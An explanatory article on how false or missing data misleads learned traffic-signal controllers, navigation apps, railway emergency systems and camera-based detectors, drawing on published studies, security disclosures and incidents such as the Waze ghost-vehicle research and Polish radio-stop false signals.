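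Stern and Kiani published these results as charts without a table of values, so the size of the effect is difficult to compare with Cologne. Their controllers also had far less training, with 10 episodes of 200 steps each compared with 100,000 steps in Cologne, so some of the fragility might disappear with more training. Stern and Kiani's more general argument against learned control is that engineers can calculate limits on how badly a traditional actuated controller will perform with degraded data, while learned controllers come with no such guarantee.

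In the Cologne study, a fixed-time plan gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds, whatever the attacker reported. The learned controller still did better under the worst version of the realistic attack, with an average wait of 28.4 seconds. It did worse than the fixed-time plan only when the attacker had full access to the controller and could change all 16 numbers in either direction, which raised the wait to about 56 seconds. Saleh and colleagues consider this attack impossible for someone at the roadside, although a person who had broken into the computer that assembles the reports could presumably do it.

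On these figures, waits are shorter with the learned signal under attack than with a timetable that nobody can attack. But the preprint does not explain how the researchers chose the timetable, and its 38.9-second wait looks poor, at more than seven times the learned controller's normal wait. In the earlier simulation of an IoT-enabled intersection, learned control cut delay by 46.3%, so the delay under fixed-time control was less than twice as long. At that ratio, a timetable in Cologne would give a wait of about 10 seconds, shorter than the learned controller's 15.4 seconds under the 10-car attack. The two studies used different intersections and measures, so the 10 seconds is only an illustration, but the Cologne result depends on the quality of the timetable, because any plan with a wait below 15.4 seconds would reverse it.

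A learned signal may still be a better choice overall than a good timetable. With waits of 10 seconds for the timetable, and 5.3 seconds for the learned signal on a normal day and 15.4 under attack, the learned signal has the lower average wait unless attacks take up nearly half of the time. The case for a timetable is stronger where a rare bad hour matters more than the yearly average, as on a route to a hospital.

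The 14.8 seconds for the other three approaches is itself an average, so drivers on one of them may have waited much longer than those on the others. The preprint gives no separate figures by approach for the fixed-time plan, so we can't tell from it whether every driver was still better off with the learned signal. A fixed-time plan at least guarantees each approach its share of green in every cycle.

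Fixed-time signals are also somewhat exposed to false data, because their timetables are based on traffic measurements. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (2016) analyses an attack that falsifies these measurements. Such an attack works more slowly than one on signals that learn, because it has no effect until someone calculates a new plan. An engineer therefore has a chance to notice the odd numbers first. But once the bad plan is running, it stays wrong until someone replaces it.

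### When detectors fail instead

An attacker who can only add cars is a special case, because a broken detector often makes real cars disappear from the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* describes sensor failures as common in practice but leaves them to future research. Li and colleagues tested such failures on simulated networks of 12 intersections in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou, comparing fixed-time control, two learned controllers and max-pressure control, an adaptive method that involves no learning. In its basic form, max-pressure gives the green to the movements with the longest queues relative to the queues on the roads they lead into.

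This comparison can separate the effect of learning from the effect of using live data. The table shows average travel times for one of the Jinan datasets. For the first column of results, the researchers added random noise to the readings. For the other two, they removed all data from one or two of the four directions.

| Controller | Noisy readings | One direction missing | Two directions missing |
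|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 428 s | 428 s | 428 s |
| Max-pressure | 321 s | 352 s | 1,060 s |
| Advanced-CoLight (learned) | 497 s | 343 s | 699 s |
| Advanced-MpLight (learned) | 435 s | 552 s | 1,046 s |

The learned controllers were more exposed to noisy readings. Max-pressure outperformed fixed-time control on all five Jinan and Hangzhou datasets at both noise levels. Advanced-CoLight did worse than fixed-time control on all five with the type of noise shown in the table. Its worst result was in Hangzhou, where trips took 982 seconds, compared with 496 under fixed-time control.

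The order changed when data from two directions was missing. All three adaptive controllers did worse than fixed-time control on every dataset, and max-pressure did worst each time. The likely reason is that missing data reached the controllers as zeros, which look the same as an empty road. Max-pressure favours long queues, so it does not prioritise that road for a green light, and the cars there keep waiting. The learned controllers received the same zeros, but their policies do not follow queue length so strictly. The study was meant to demonstrate a method for reconstructing bad readings, which gave Li and colleagues a reason to choose harsh conditions, but the conditions were equally harsh for all the controllers.

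A learned signal can also cope with many detector failures if they are scattered. *Sim2Signal* switched off individual lane detectors at random in a simulation of Tempe, Arizona. With up to half of them off, average travel time under the learned controller stayed at about 155 seconds, compared with 198 seconds under fixed-time control. With 70% off, it rose to 370 seconds. Max-pressure control did worse than fixed-time control throughout, at 269 to 504 seconds. Half the detectors were also missing in the worst tests by Li and colleagues, but there the controller had no data from two whole directions. In Tempe, most approaches probably kept at least one working lane detector, which may have been enough to show that cars were waiting.

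The Tempe result suggests that the number of broken detectors is a poor measure of the danger. In *Sim2Signal*'s tests of sensing problems across ten networks, failed detectors typically did the least harm, and detectors that covered only a short stretch of road before the stop line did the most. The benchmark also tested methods meant to prepare a learned controller for imperfect sensors. In some tests with failed detectors, even the best of these methods left travel times longer than using none of them.

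Another option is to give the controller a second source of data. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) simulated detectors that miss some vehicles in 30% of lanes. As the share of missed vehicles rose, a max-pressure controller that relied on measured queues performed much worse, while a version that also used connected-vehicle data was much less affected. However, the attacker in Cologne falsified connected-vehicle reports, so a city that adds them to guard against broken detectors also gives attackers a new way to feed its signals false data.

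## When has false or missing data misdirected or stopped real traffic?

False data has stopped trains in Poland and England, and missing data has apparently sent drivers towards wildfires in Los Angeles. Most of the evidence about traffic lights comes from researchers who found and reported weaknesses. The table sorts the main cases by cause and by who or what made the decision.

| Case | Kind | Who or what decided |
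|---|---|---|
| Wireless road detectors, 2014 | Researcher's finding, no known attack | Signal controller |
| Drivers sent towards fires, Los Angeles, 2017 | Accident, no attacker | Navigation software, then the driver |
| False vehicles on Waze, 2018 | Researcher demonstration | Navigation software |
| Phones in a handcart, Berlin, 2020 | Prank, as a work of art | Navigation software |
| False stop signals, Polish railways, 2023–2025 | Deliberate, motives disputed | The trains' automatic brakes |
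| Priority radio at Dutch traffic lights, 2024 | Researcher demonstration | Signal controller |
| Picture of a broken bridge, Lancaster, 2025 | Hoax, author unknown | Railway staff |

### From a phone's position to a detour

Google Maps and Waze, another navigation app owned by Google, work out traffic speeds from their users' phones. Each phone reports its position at short intervals, and Google calculates its speed from how far it has moved between reports. Google then combines the speeds of all the phones on a stretch of road to show on the map whether the road is clear or congested.

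The companies keep their formulas secret, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ghost Riders*, inferred Waze's method from what its map displayed. They found that Waze did not use a plain average. It gave extra weight to whichever group of cars was larger, the fast ones or the slow ones:

speed shown = (speed of larger group × cars in it + average speed of all cars × cars in smaller group) / all cars

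If three drivers pass at 30 mph and one at 10 mph, the plain average is 25 mph, but the formula gives (30 × 3 + 25 × 1) / 4, or about 29 mph. The slow car has little effect on the result, which is sensible because its driver may just be looking for a parking space.

The app then converts speed into travel time. Two miles take 3 minutes at 40 mph and 12 minutes at 10 mph. If a detour takes 7 minutes, the app keeps drivers on the road in the first case and diverts them in the second. Waze repeats this comparison throughout the trip and changes the route automatically. Wang and colleagues point out that a jam triggers a detour only if the alternative is faster.

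### Cars that were not there

Wang and colleagues used software that imitated phones to place false vehicles on Waze's live map. Where there were no real users nearby, one slow false vehicle created a jam on the map, and the same happened on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. In one test, Waze rerouted the researchers' test user around a false jam. The researchers could also report false accidents and road closures. Google Maps displayed false events from Waze, such as accidents, without verifying them, but it did not show the false jams.

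The researchers chose remote roads, worked mostly between 2 and 5 a.m., and stopped two tests because real users came near. They believe they diverted nobody. The experiment shows that a live service accepted false vehicles, but it is weaker evidence about busy streets, where data from real drivers would outweigh data from a single false vehicle. An attacker would need more false vehicles there, and the researchers worried most about how many one person could run. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and the colluding cars in the Monaco simulation used the same idea.

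Wang and colleagues told Google about their work and write that it led to significant improvements in Waze's security. According to Mobile World Live, Waze publicly defended the app against the research, saying it constantly reviewed its protections.

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 phones running Google Maps through Berlin, and the map falsely marked the street as congested. Weckert claims in *Google Maps Hacks* (2020) that this sends cars onto other routes. 9to5Google at first warned in *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* that he might have faked the stunt. A Google spokesperson then confirmed that Maps normally treats a large number of devices in one place as proof of a jam. Neither Weckert nor 9to5Google reports how many drivers were diverted, so the effect on the map is better established than the effect on traffic.

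The false jam also disappeared from the map when just one other vehicle using Maps drove past. Under the formula that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, 99 slow phones would have far outweighed one car, so Google Maps apparently combined its data differently. Removing the jam made physical sense, because nobody can drive at normal speed through a real one.

Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where Google Maps had mistaken the crowd for a traffic jam, according to Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*. Nobody there was trying to deceive the app. The resulting detour may even have helped drivers, since the street was full of demonstrators.

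### Empty roads near a fire

On 6 December 2017, the Skirball Fire closed part of Interstate 405 in Los Angeles, and thousands of drivers looked for another route through the hills. Navigation apps sent some of them into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders, officials said, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). The police warned that the apps favoured roads with light traffic, and that these roads were empty because of the fires, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017).

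The phone data may have been accurate, because the streets probably were clear, but the apps had no information about why. KPCC explains that nobody had sent them the borders of the evacuation zone, so an empty road close to the flames could look like a fast route. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker or a broken device, and checking that every phone was genuine would not have prevented it.

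KPCC offers this explanation only as a possibility. The other evidence is mostly officials' statements and drivers' complaints, such as those in USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), rather than records of the routes the apps chose. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the apps would only have had to compare travel times as they ordinarily do. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) noted that the police did not allege a systematic fault. A day after the first reports, a police spokesman told reporters that drivers could use the apps near the fires, but with caution, according to CNET's *California wildfires* (2017).

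The detours could endanger residents as well as the drivers. City councillor Paul Koretz said the extra cars congested streets that officials were trying to clear so that residents could get out and fire engines could get in. He introduced a motion asking city departments to report on coordination with the app companies, and claimed that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent a repeat, MyNewsLA reported.

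He was probably too optimistic. An app can avoid an evacuation zone only if it has the zone's current boundaries, and these were changing quickly. Waze marked about 150 road segments as closed, but a spokeswoman said the company struggled to keep up with the fires, according to Carrier Management (2017). The city was also slow to pass on closures. Its transport department told KPCC that reports from officers on the ground went through several checks before they reached Waze.

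Those checks prevent false closures like those Wang and colleagues could add to the map from a computer, but during a fire they also delay real ones. One remedy would be to trust officers' reports immediately and keep the slower checks for everyone else, although this would make officers' accounts a more attractive target for attackers.

### Road detectors and priority radio

A false reading can also enter a traffic signal through the link between the detector and the controller. In 2014, Cesar Cerrudo of the security company IOActive reported that wireless road detectors made by Sensys Networks sent their readings unencrypted. Someone nearby could alter the data or install software that disabled a detector. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control system security, said in its advisory *Sensys Networks Traffic Sensor Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2014) that the lights might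 fall back on preset timings if a detector were disabled.

ICS-CERT judged that false data "may have limited impact" on an intersection and that an attack would take a high level of skill. It knew of no public tool that targeted these weaknesses. The limited impact is consistent with how actuated signals work, because their maximum green time limits how long falsely detected cars can hold up the other road.

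Sensys said that its equipment already had features to protect against "attempts to insert false detection data", according to Dark Reading's *Researcher Finds Potholes In Vehicle Traffic Control Systems*. It still released software updates that let the receiver verify which device sent the readings, which suggests that the earlier protection was incomplete.

IAPP's *Smart cities susceptible to hackers still* reports that Cerrudo tested detectors in San Francisco a year after his first report and found them still unencrypted. That does not prove that they still accepted false readings, because encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, not from forging them. The controller mainly needs authentication, which prevents forgery. Even a good update protects only the intersections where it is installed.

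A weakness in Dutch traffic lights is harder to repair. Ambulances, fire engines and police cars in the Netherlands can use short-range radio to turn traffic lights green. Buses use the same system. Dutch News' *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the security researcher Alwin Peppels showed that a device imitating an emergency vehicle's transmitter could turn a light from red to green. NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers* (2024) reported that the weakness affects tens of thousands of lights and can be exploited from several kilometres away.

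Road authorities have to replace these lights because no update can fix them, and they expect the work to take until at least 2030. Until then, the lights must either accept the messages or stop giving ambulances priority. Ending priority would harm patients every day to prevent an attack that may never happen, so keeping it is probably better, at least while the only known misuse is a demonstration.

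According to Dutch News, newer traffic lights are immune to this attack because they use other systems, but some new systems have had a similar weakness. NL Times' *Smart traffic lights can be manipulated* describes how Wesley Neelen of the Dutch security company Zolder posed as a cyclist over a remote connection and got a smart traffic light to turn green. He said that nobody checked whether users were who they claimed to be. Replacing the old radio will therefore help only if the new system verifies the sender.

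### False stop signals on Polish railways

Polish trains have an emergency system called radio-stop. A certain radio signal makes every train within a few kilometres brake automatically. The signal is neither encrypted nor authenticated, so trains brake whether a railway worker sends it as a warning or someone else sends it as a prank.

Late on Friday 25 August 2023, false signals mixed with the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin halted about 20 trains in north-west Poland. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* reported that trains were running again within hours. On Sunday, more false signals stopped trains in the north-east, and police detained two men in a flat in Białystok. One was a police officer, whom the force suspended. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system*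 (2023) reported that prosecutors charged both men with endangering traffic and instilling a sense of threat.

Another false signal followed in the south-west two hours after the arrests, according to TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages*. The signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over the weekend, officials said in Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). By 1 p.m. the following Tuesday, they had stopped another 25 in four regions, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*.

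A deputy interior minister saw the stops as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The security website Niebezpiecznik thought a prank was more likely, because sending the signal requires no hacking. Earlier cases at least partly support the website. Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads an association of Polish security officers, told Industrial Cyber that the railway records several hundred misuses in a normal year, or roughly one a day. A few false signals over a weekend are therefore not by themselves evidence of a foreign operation. Whoever played the anthem wanted to suggest Russia, but a prankster could have done that as easily as an agent. News coverage of the first stops may also have encouraged imitators.

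People also disagreed about the danger. PKP PLK said that the false signals affected timetables and did not threaten passengers. Piotr Combik, a transport specialist in the same association, explained that radio-stop can only apply the brakes and cannot change a signal or a route. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) considered a later case more serious. On 3 April 2025, it had a 57-year-old man arrested in Wrocław. The agency said he had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year and had created a risk of a large-scale transport disaster (ABW, 2025). Combik's explanation suggests that such a disaster was unlikely, although repeated emergency stops could still injure someone standing in a carriage.

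The train stops first, which keeps the system safe if the emergency is real, and staff now limit the delay by checking the signal afterwards. The signaller and the driver talk by radio, and if there was no real emergency, the train continues within minutes, PKP PLK's president said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*.

A technical fix is taking longer. In 2024, PKP PLK began replacing 500 old radio sets with models whose modified signal is harder to imitate, according to the Polish Ministry of Infrastructure. The old system can be switched off completely only when a digital network, GSM-R, is in operation. Combik warns that trains also brake when they lose their connection to GSM-R, and that one of its control centres serves far more trains than a single false radio-stop signal can reach. An attack on GSM-R might be harder to carry out,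 but a successful one might stop more traffic.

### A bridge that had not collapsed

In Lancaster, in north-west England, people decided to stop trains because of a false picture. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the area on the night of 3 December 2025, a picture spread on social media that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, which carries a railway line. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at about 00:30 and suspended all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. They found no damage, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00, according to Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*.

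The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland. At that hour the line carries mostly freight and sleeper trains, so the railway expert Tony Miles thought few passengers would have noticed. Sleeper trains run slowly and can make up lost time. The same 90-minute closure during a morning rush hour would have affected far more people.

The evidence that the picture was false is much stronger than the evidence that AI made it. Engineers inspected the bridge, and a BBC reporter who visited found it intact. The BBC relied on a chatbot for the AI claim, and the chatbot found signs of manipulation. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* calls the picture only "suspected" AI, while OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident. Whether AI was used made little difference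 to the railway, because a fake made with an old photo-editing program could also have stopped the trains. AI tools mainly make such a picture quicker to produce, which matters in the hours after an earthquake.

Wilkins writes in *Officials Halt Dozens of Trains Due to AI Hoax* that the officials took the picture at face value. But in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament on 22 December, the rail minister, Lord Hendy (2025), said Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. When such a report comes in, staff stop or slow the trains and send someone to look, while checking the report against information from drivers, cameras and structural sensors.

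Hendy's defence is convincing on the decision to stop trains. If a train on a broken bridge would do 10,000 times as much harm as a 90-minute closure, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of real damage is above 1 in 10,000. Just after an earthquake, with a picture of a collapse circulating, it would be hard to put the chance lower than that.

Naomi Owusu, who runs a digital publishing company, argued that railways should verify such pictures before acting on them. She noticed strange lighting and a missing metal fence, but said that no single detail proved the picture was fake. Even proof of a forgery would not have shown that the bridge was safe, because the earthquake could still have damaged it. Only evidence about the bridge could show that, so it seems better to stop trains while checking than to check before stopping them.

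It is less clear whether the closure had to last 90 minutes. Hendy lists cameras and structural sensors among the available tools, but he does not say whether this bridge had them or what finally satisfied the staff. If a camera could have shown an intact bridge within minutes, most of the delay was avoidable. This will matter more if hoaxes become common, because each one takes almost no effort to make. The British Transport Police knew about the incident but said they were not investigating it.

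### What experts had feared

In a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, 76 cybersecurity experts ranked nine smart-city technologies by their technical weaknesses, their appeal to attackers and the harm an attack could do. They placed emergency alerts, video surveillance and smart traffic lights among the most vulnerable, according to *Cyber experts rank riskiest smart city systems* (Wray, 2021). Eighteen of the experts said that tampering with traffic lights could cause accidents and gridlock and delay emergency vehicles. Ten described panic or unrest after false emergency alerts.

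The cases involving traffic lights have been milder so far. Cerrudo, Peppels and Neelen exposed weaknesses without causing gridlock. A 2023 incident in the Polish city of Olsztyn came closer to what experts feared, disabling the city's traffic control and ticket sales systems for several weeks, according to Industrial Cyber, but it is listed as an intrusion into computer systems rather than a case of false readings. False data has caused disruption mostly on railways, where a single doubtful message is enough to stop a train because stopping is the safe response.

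The experts also expected nation-states and insiders to be the most effective attackers. The people identified in the deliberate cases were an artist, several researchers and a few men with radios, and none is known to have worked for a foreign government. The experts judged who would be most effective, not who would be most likely to try, so these cases don't prove them wrong. A skilled attacker might also leave little trace. If someone altered a detector's readings slightly, the city would probably assume the detector was broken and send a repair crew.

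## Why do camera systems report guns, fires and crashes that are not there?

Camera software can report an event that never happened even when the picture is clear and nobody has tampered with it. Kristi Buckley, who lives in Houston, got an alert from her Wyze home-security camera that her neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the neighbour's car with its brake lights glowing in the dark. She keeps getting the false fire alert, according to *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times also carried.

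Two kinds of software produce alarms like this. An object detector scores regions of an image and raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. A vision-language model writes a description based partly on the image and partly on what usually appears together in its training data. Wyze's alerts are written descriptions, so a vision-language model probably produced the fire alert. Many gun and smoke alarms use object detectors, which are simpler.

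### How a detector turns an image into an alarm

A detector draws boxes around the parts of an image that may contain an object it has learned to find, and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system then needs one decision for the whole image. The standard rule, as Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, describes it, uses only the highest score:

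raise an alarm if the highest box score ≥ threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, a single box that scores 0.8 around a lamp is enough for a fire alarm. Another rule lets weak boxes add up, by combining the three highest scores:

combined score = 1 − (1 − c1) × (1 − c2) × (1 − c3)

Three boxes that score 0.3 each would not raise an alarm under the first rule, but they would under the second, which gives them a combined score of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66.

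The score is not the probability of a fire. Sandireddy ran two publicly available detectors on 4,306 images from D-Fire, a collection that includes many scenes people could mistake for fire or smoke. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To bring both down to 5%, Sandireddy had to lower the threshold to about 0.28 for the first detector and 0.42 for the second. An operator who keeps the default setting therefore doesn't know how many fires the system will miss, unless somebody has tested it on images with known answers.

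At those adjusted thresholds, 2.3% and 1.4% of the images without fire or smoke produced a false positive. Allowing only 1% of fires to go unreported raised these shares to 9.2% and 6.9%. The threshold had to drop very low to approach that 1% target because some fires were so small or faint that the detector drew no box around them.

The false positives with the highest scores included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. One of the detectors also reacted to street lights at night. These images resemble smoke or flames, and the detector worked from single images, so it could not check whether the "smoke" drifted or the "flame" flickered.

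Guns are harder to detect than fires in some ways. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists difficulties including how small guns appear in the frame, poor video quality and similar objects that people hold at unusual angles. At a distance, a dark elongated object may cover too few pixels to show whether it is a gun or an umbrella. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector marked a book in a student's hand as a gun. The error disappeared when the researchers added information about the student's body position. This single example gives no error rate, but it suggests that the detector had relied too much on the object's outline. Systems in real use have also mistaken a clarinet and a bag of crisps for guns, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

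Even when a detector correctly finds a stopped car, one frame cannot show whether the car has broken down or is waiting in a queue. Software therefore adds a rule, such as treating any car that has stood still for 30 seconds as an incident, but this rule also flags a driver waiting for someone to cross. Similarly, a detector can count the people in a running crowd and a tracker can measure their speed, but people run for a bus about as fast as they run from a gunman.

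### How a vision-language model arrives at a fire

A vision-language model typically joins two networks. One turns the image into a list of numbers, and the other, a language model, takes those numbers as input together with a question or instruction. The language model then produces its text piece by piece:

next word = a probable word, given the image, the instruction and the words so far

The model learns these probabilities from its training data. Suppose that nine out of ten training captions for a red glow on a house at night mention a fire, because people rarely photograph and caption a neighbour parking. On Buckley's street, the same glow comes from a car on most evenings. A model that relies on the caption frequencies will then describe a fire on an ordinary evening, especially when the picture is too dark to show the car clearly. It could also describe a car stopped at an odd angle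 as a crash, or a running crowd as people fleeing an attack.

How much of this applies to Buckley's camera is unknown. The alert was false, the video showed brake lights, and the same camera also reported a tornado when a funnel-shaped reflection appeared in her window. Wyze's marketing chief, Dave Crosby, said there were "billions of unique scenarios" that the models still had to learn. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, said such systems recognise visual patterns very well but have no common sense. Both explanations are general, and neither man described a technical examination of this alert. The language model may have been biased towards "fire", the image network may have failed to detect the outline of the car in the dark, or both.

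There is better evidence that hallucinations in general come partly from inside the model. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) located internal pathways linked to reports of absent objects and changed their strength. On a difficult set of questions, this cut the hallucination rate of one version of Llama 3.2 by 14 percentage points, or 76%, and that of Qwen3-VL by 4.4 points, or 52%. The images stayed the same, so poor picture quality cannot explain the whole problem. On a second test, however, Qwen3-VL's rate of inventing objects fell by only 10%, and that of a larger version of InternVL3 hardly changed. The correct answer to every question on that test was "no", so any change that made a model answer "no" more often would also have counted as an improvement.

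### Crashes in videos without a crash

In *CCTVBench*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report traffic accidents that are not in the video. They took 305 videos of real accidents and used a video generator to make a second version of each, with the same road and camera angle but no accident. GPT-5 wrote pairs of questions about the videos, and people checked them. One question in each pair is about something that happened in the accident video, such as one car hitting another from the side. The other is about something plausible that did not happen, such as a rear-end collision. The correct answer to both is no for the accident-free version.

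Each of the 1,776 question pairs therefore requires four answers, one yes and three noes. A model that guessed at random would get all four right about 6% of the time. The table shows six of the 14 models. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the share of question pairs for which the model said yes to at least one invented event on the accident-free video.

| Model | All four answers right | Both right on the accident video | Invented event on the accident-free video |
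|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 56.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.6% | 26.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 10.7% | 27.9% | 23.6% |
| VideoLLaMA3 7B | 6.6% | 36.4% | 78.2% |
| VideoChatGPT 7B | 4.1% | 18.6% | 80.2% |

Qwen3-VL 8B reported the fewest nonexistent events of all 14 models, largely because it answered "no" so often. It got both questions right on only 28% of the accident videos. GPT-5 mini did much better on those videos but reported nonexistent events nearly twice as often. A low false-positive rate therefore means little without the miss rate.

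The 44.5% is the share of pairs in which the model made at least one error, so its error rate on single questions must lie between about 22% and 44.5%. All the questions suggested something about an accident, and the model might have invented less if asked only to describe the video. But an operator who uses a model to check a crash alarm would ask the same kind of leading question. The accident-free videos are artificial, but a simple classifier could barely tell them from real ones, with 53.6% accuracy.

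Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models relying on the wording of the question. Accidents follow familiar patterns, so a model can often guess a good answer without using much of the video. They also tested adjusting each answer by subtracting part of what the model predicted for the matching video, which weakens whatever the two videos have in common and strengthens the difference. Qwen3-VL 8B's share of fully correct answers rose from 10.7% to 18.6%, which fits this explanation. The method is not ready for use with live cameras, because a live camera has no matching video in which the suspected crash does or does not happen.

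All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Half of the benchmark's videos show an accident, so it also does not measure how often a camera on an ordinary street would raise a false alarm.

### Forty-two clips from Carmel

For *TAU-R1*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 342 clips from 28 roadside cameras at roundabouts in Carmel, Indiana, and set aside 42 for testing. Of the test clips, 34 showed an anomaly, meaning a collision or near-collision, a wrong-way or otherwise illegal manoeuvre, or abnormal use of the road. The other eight showed normal traffic.

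The researchers compared existing models with their own system, TAU-R1, which they trained on the other 300 clips. In TAU-R1, a small model first decides whether a clip shows an anomaly, and a larger model then describes the clips that do. The table shows only the first step.

| Model | Normal clips flagged (of 8) | Anomalies missed (of 34) | Clips judged correctly (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
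| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 13 | 25 |
| Qwen3-VL, without extra training | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| TAU-R1 | 3 | 0 | 39 |

The paper gives the error counts for Qwen3-VL. The counts for GPT-5 and Gemini are calculated from the two scores it publishes for each model, one of which it labels "average precision" although the values match accuracy. GPT-5 raised no false alarms but missed nearly every anomaly, while Qwen3-VL flagged most of the normal clips. A program that labelled every clip an anomaly would have got 34 right, more than any of the three general models.

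Lin and colleagues trained TAU-R1 to err toward false positives rather than misses. In the last stage of training, they deducted 1.5 points for a missed anomaly and 1.25 for a false positive. When tested, the system missed no anomalies but falsely flagged three of the eight normal clips (37.5%). With so few clips, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, so the test cannot show whether a city could tolerate the system's false alarms. After the researchers retrained it and tested it on 42 different clips, it made one false positive and one miss.

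The Carmel data also shows that some errors depend on definitions. Lin and colleagues count a car that stops in the road to let pedestrians cross, or to yield to an emergency vehicle, as abnormal road use. If another city considered that good driving, the same accurate description of a stopped car would be a false positive there.

### Invented and overlooked road users

Tests on still images suggest that models miss real objects more often than they report objects that are not there. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,000 daytime images from a car's front camera in Boston. Each model listed the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights it identified, and the researchers compared the lists with labels by two people.

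| Model | Objects invented | Objects overlooked | Images with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 154 | 2,123 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 252 | 1,591 | 28.7% |
| LLaVA | 1,418 | 2,862 | 7.8% |

The figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, GPT-4.5-preview in February 2025, and the first version of LLaVA, an open model, in 2023. The instructions also excluded pedestrians on pavements, so a model that reported a real person there could be counted as inventing one. Even so, GPT-4o overlooked nearly 14 objects for each one it invented.

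Asking a model to flag images that are likely to mislead it seems to be of little use. In *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), people judged 64.8% of a set of road scenes from Bangladesh likely to provoke hallucinations. Three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6, were asked to flag such scenes and caught between 0% and 0.3% of them. These figures do not measure how often the models hallucinated.

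### Can a second model filter out the false positives?

Some vendors combine the two designs by having a vision-language model confirm or reject a detector's alerts. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* (2026) claims that with this check "only verified events reach human operators". It does not report how many false alerts the check removes or how many real ones it wrongly rejects.

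In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four vision-language models whether frames from surveillance videos showed a particular crime or a road accident. People had judged whether the event was visible in 5,909 of the frames. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are small enough to run on modest hardware. The study's figures do not come from NVIDIA, although two of the researchers work for a security company.

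These tests allow a rough estimate of how well a second model would filter a detector's alerts, though they did not test that setup. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts and 10 are real, a precision of 10%. If the second model made errors at the rates Cavasin and colleagues measured, the result would be as follows.

| Second model | Real alerts kept | False alerts kept | Precision after the check |
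|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 14% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 11% |

Qwen2.5-VL would remove 94% of the false alerts, which fits NVIDIA's claim, but it would also reject three quarters of the real ones. InstructBLIP would keep nearly all the real alerts but remove fewer than a fifth of the false ones. None of the four models would both remove most false alerts and keep most real ones, as an operator would want. A newer or larger model might, but somebody would have to measure both rates.

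The rate of false alarms also depends on the kind of footage. Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" for only 0.07% of frames from 50 videos of normal activity, but for 6.4% of frames from the crime and accident videos in which people could see no such event, about 90 times as often. A model that checks a detector's alerts receives mostly suspicious-looking images, so its error rate on ordinary footage would greatly understate its error rate in this role.

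The wording of the question also changed the result. When Cavasin and colleagues asked LLaVA whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the event, it returned "uncertain" for 80% of the frames. The system counted those answers as no alert, and with this question LLaVA recognised only 17% of the visible events.

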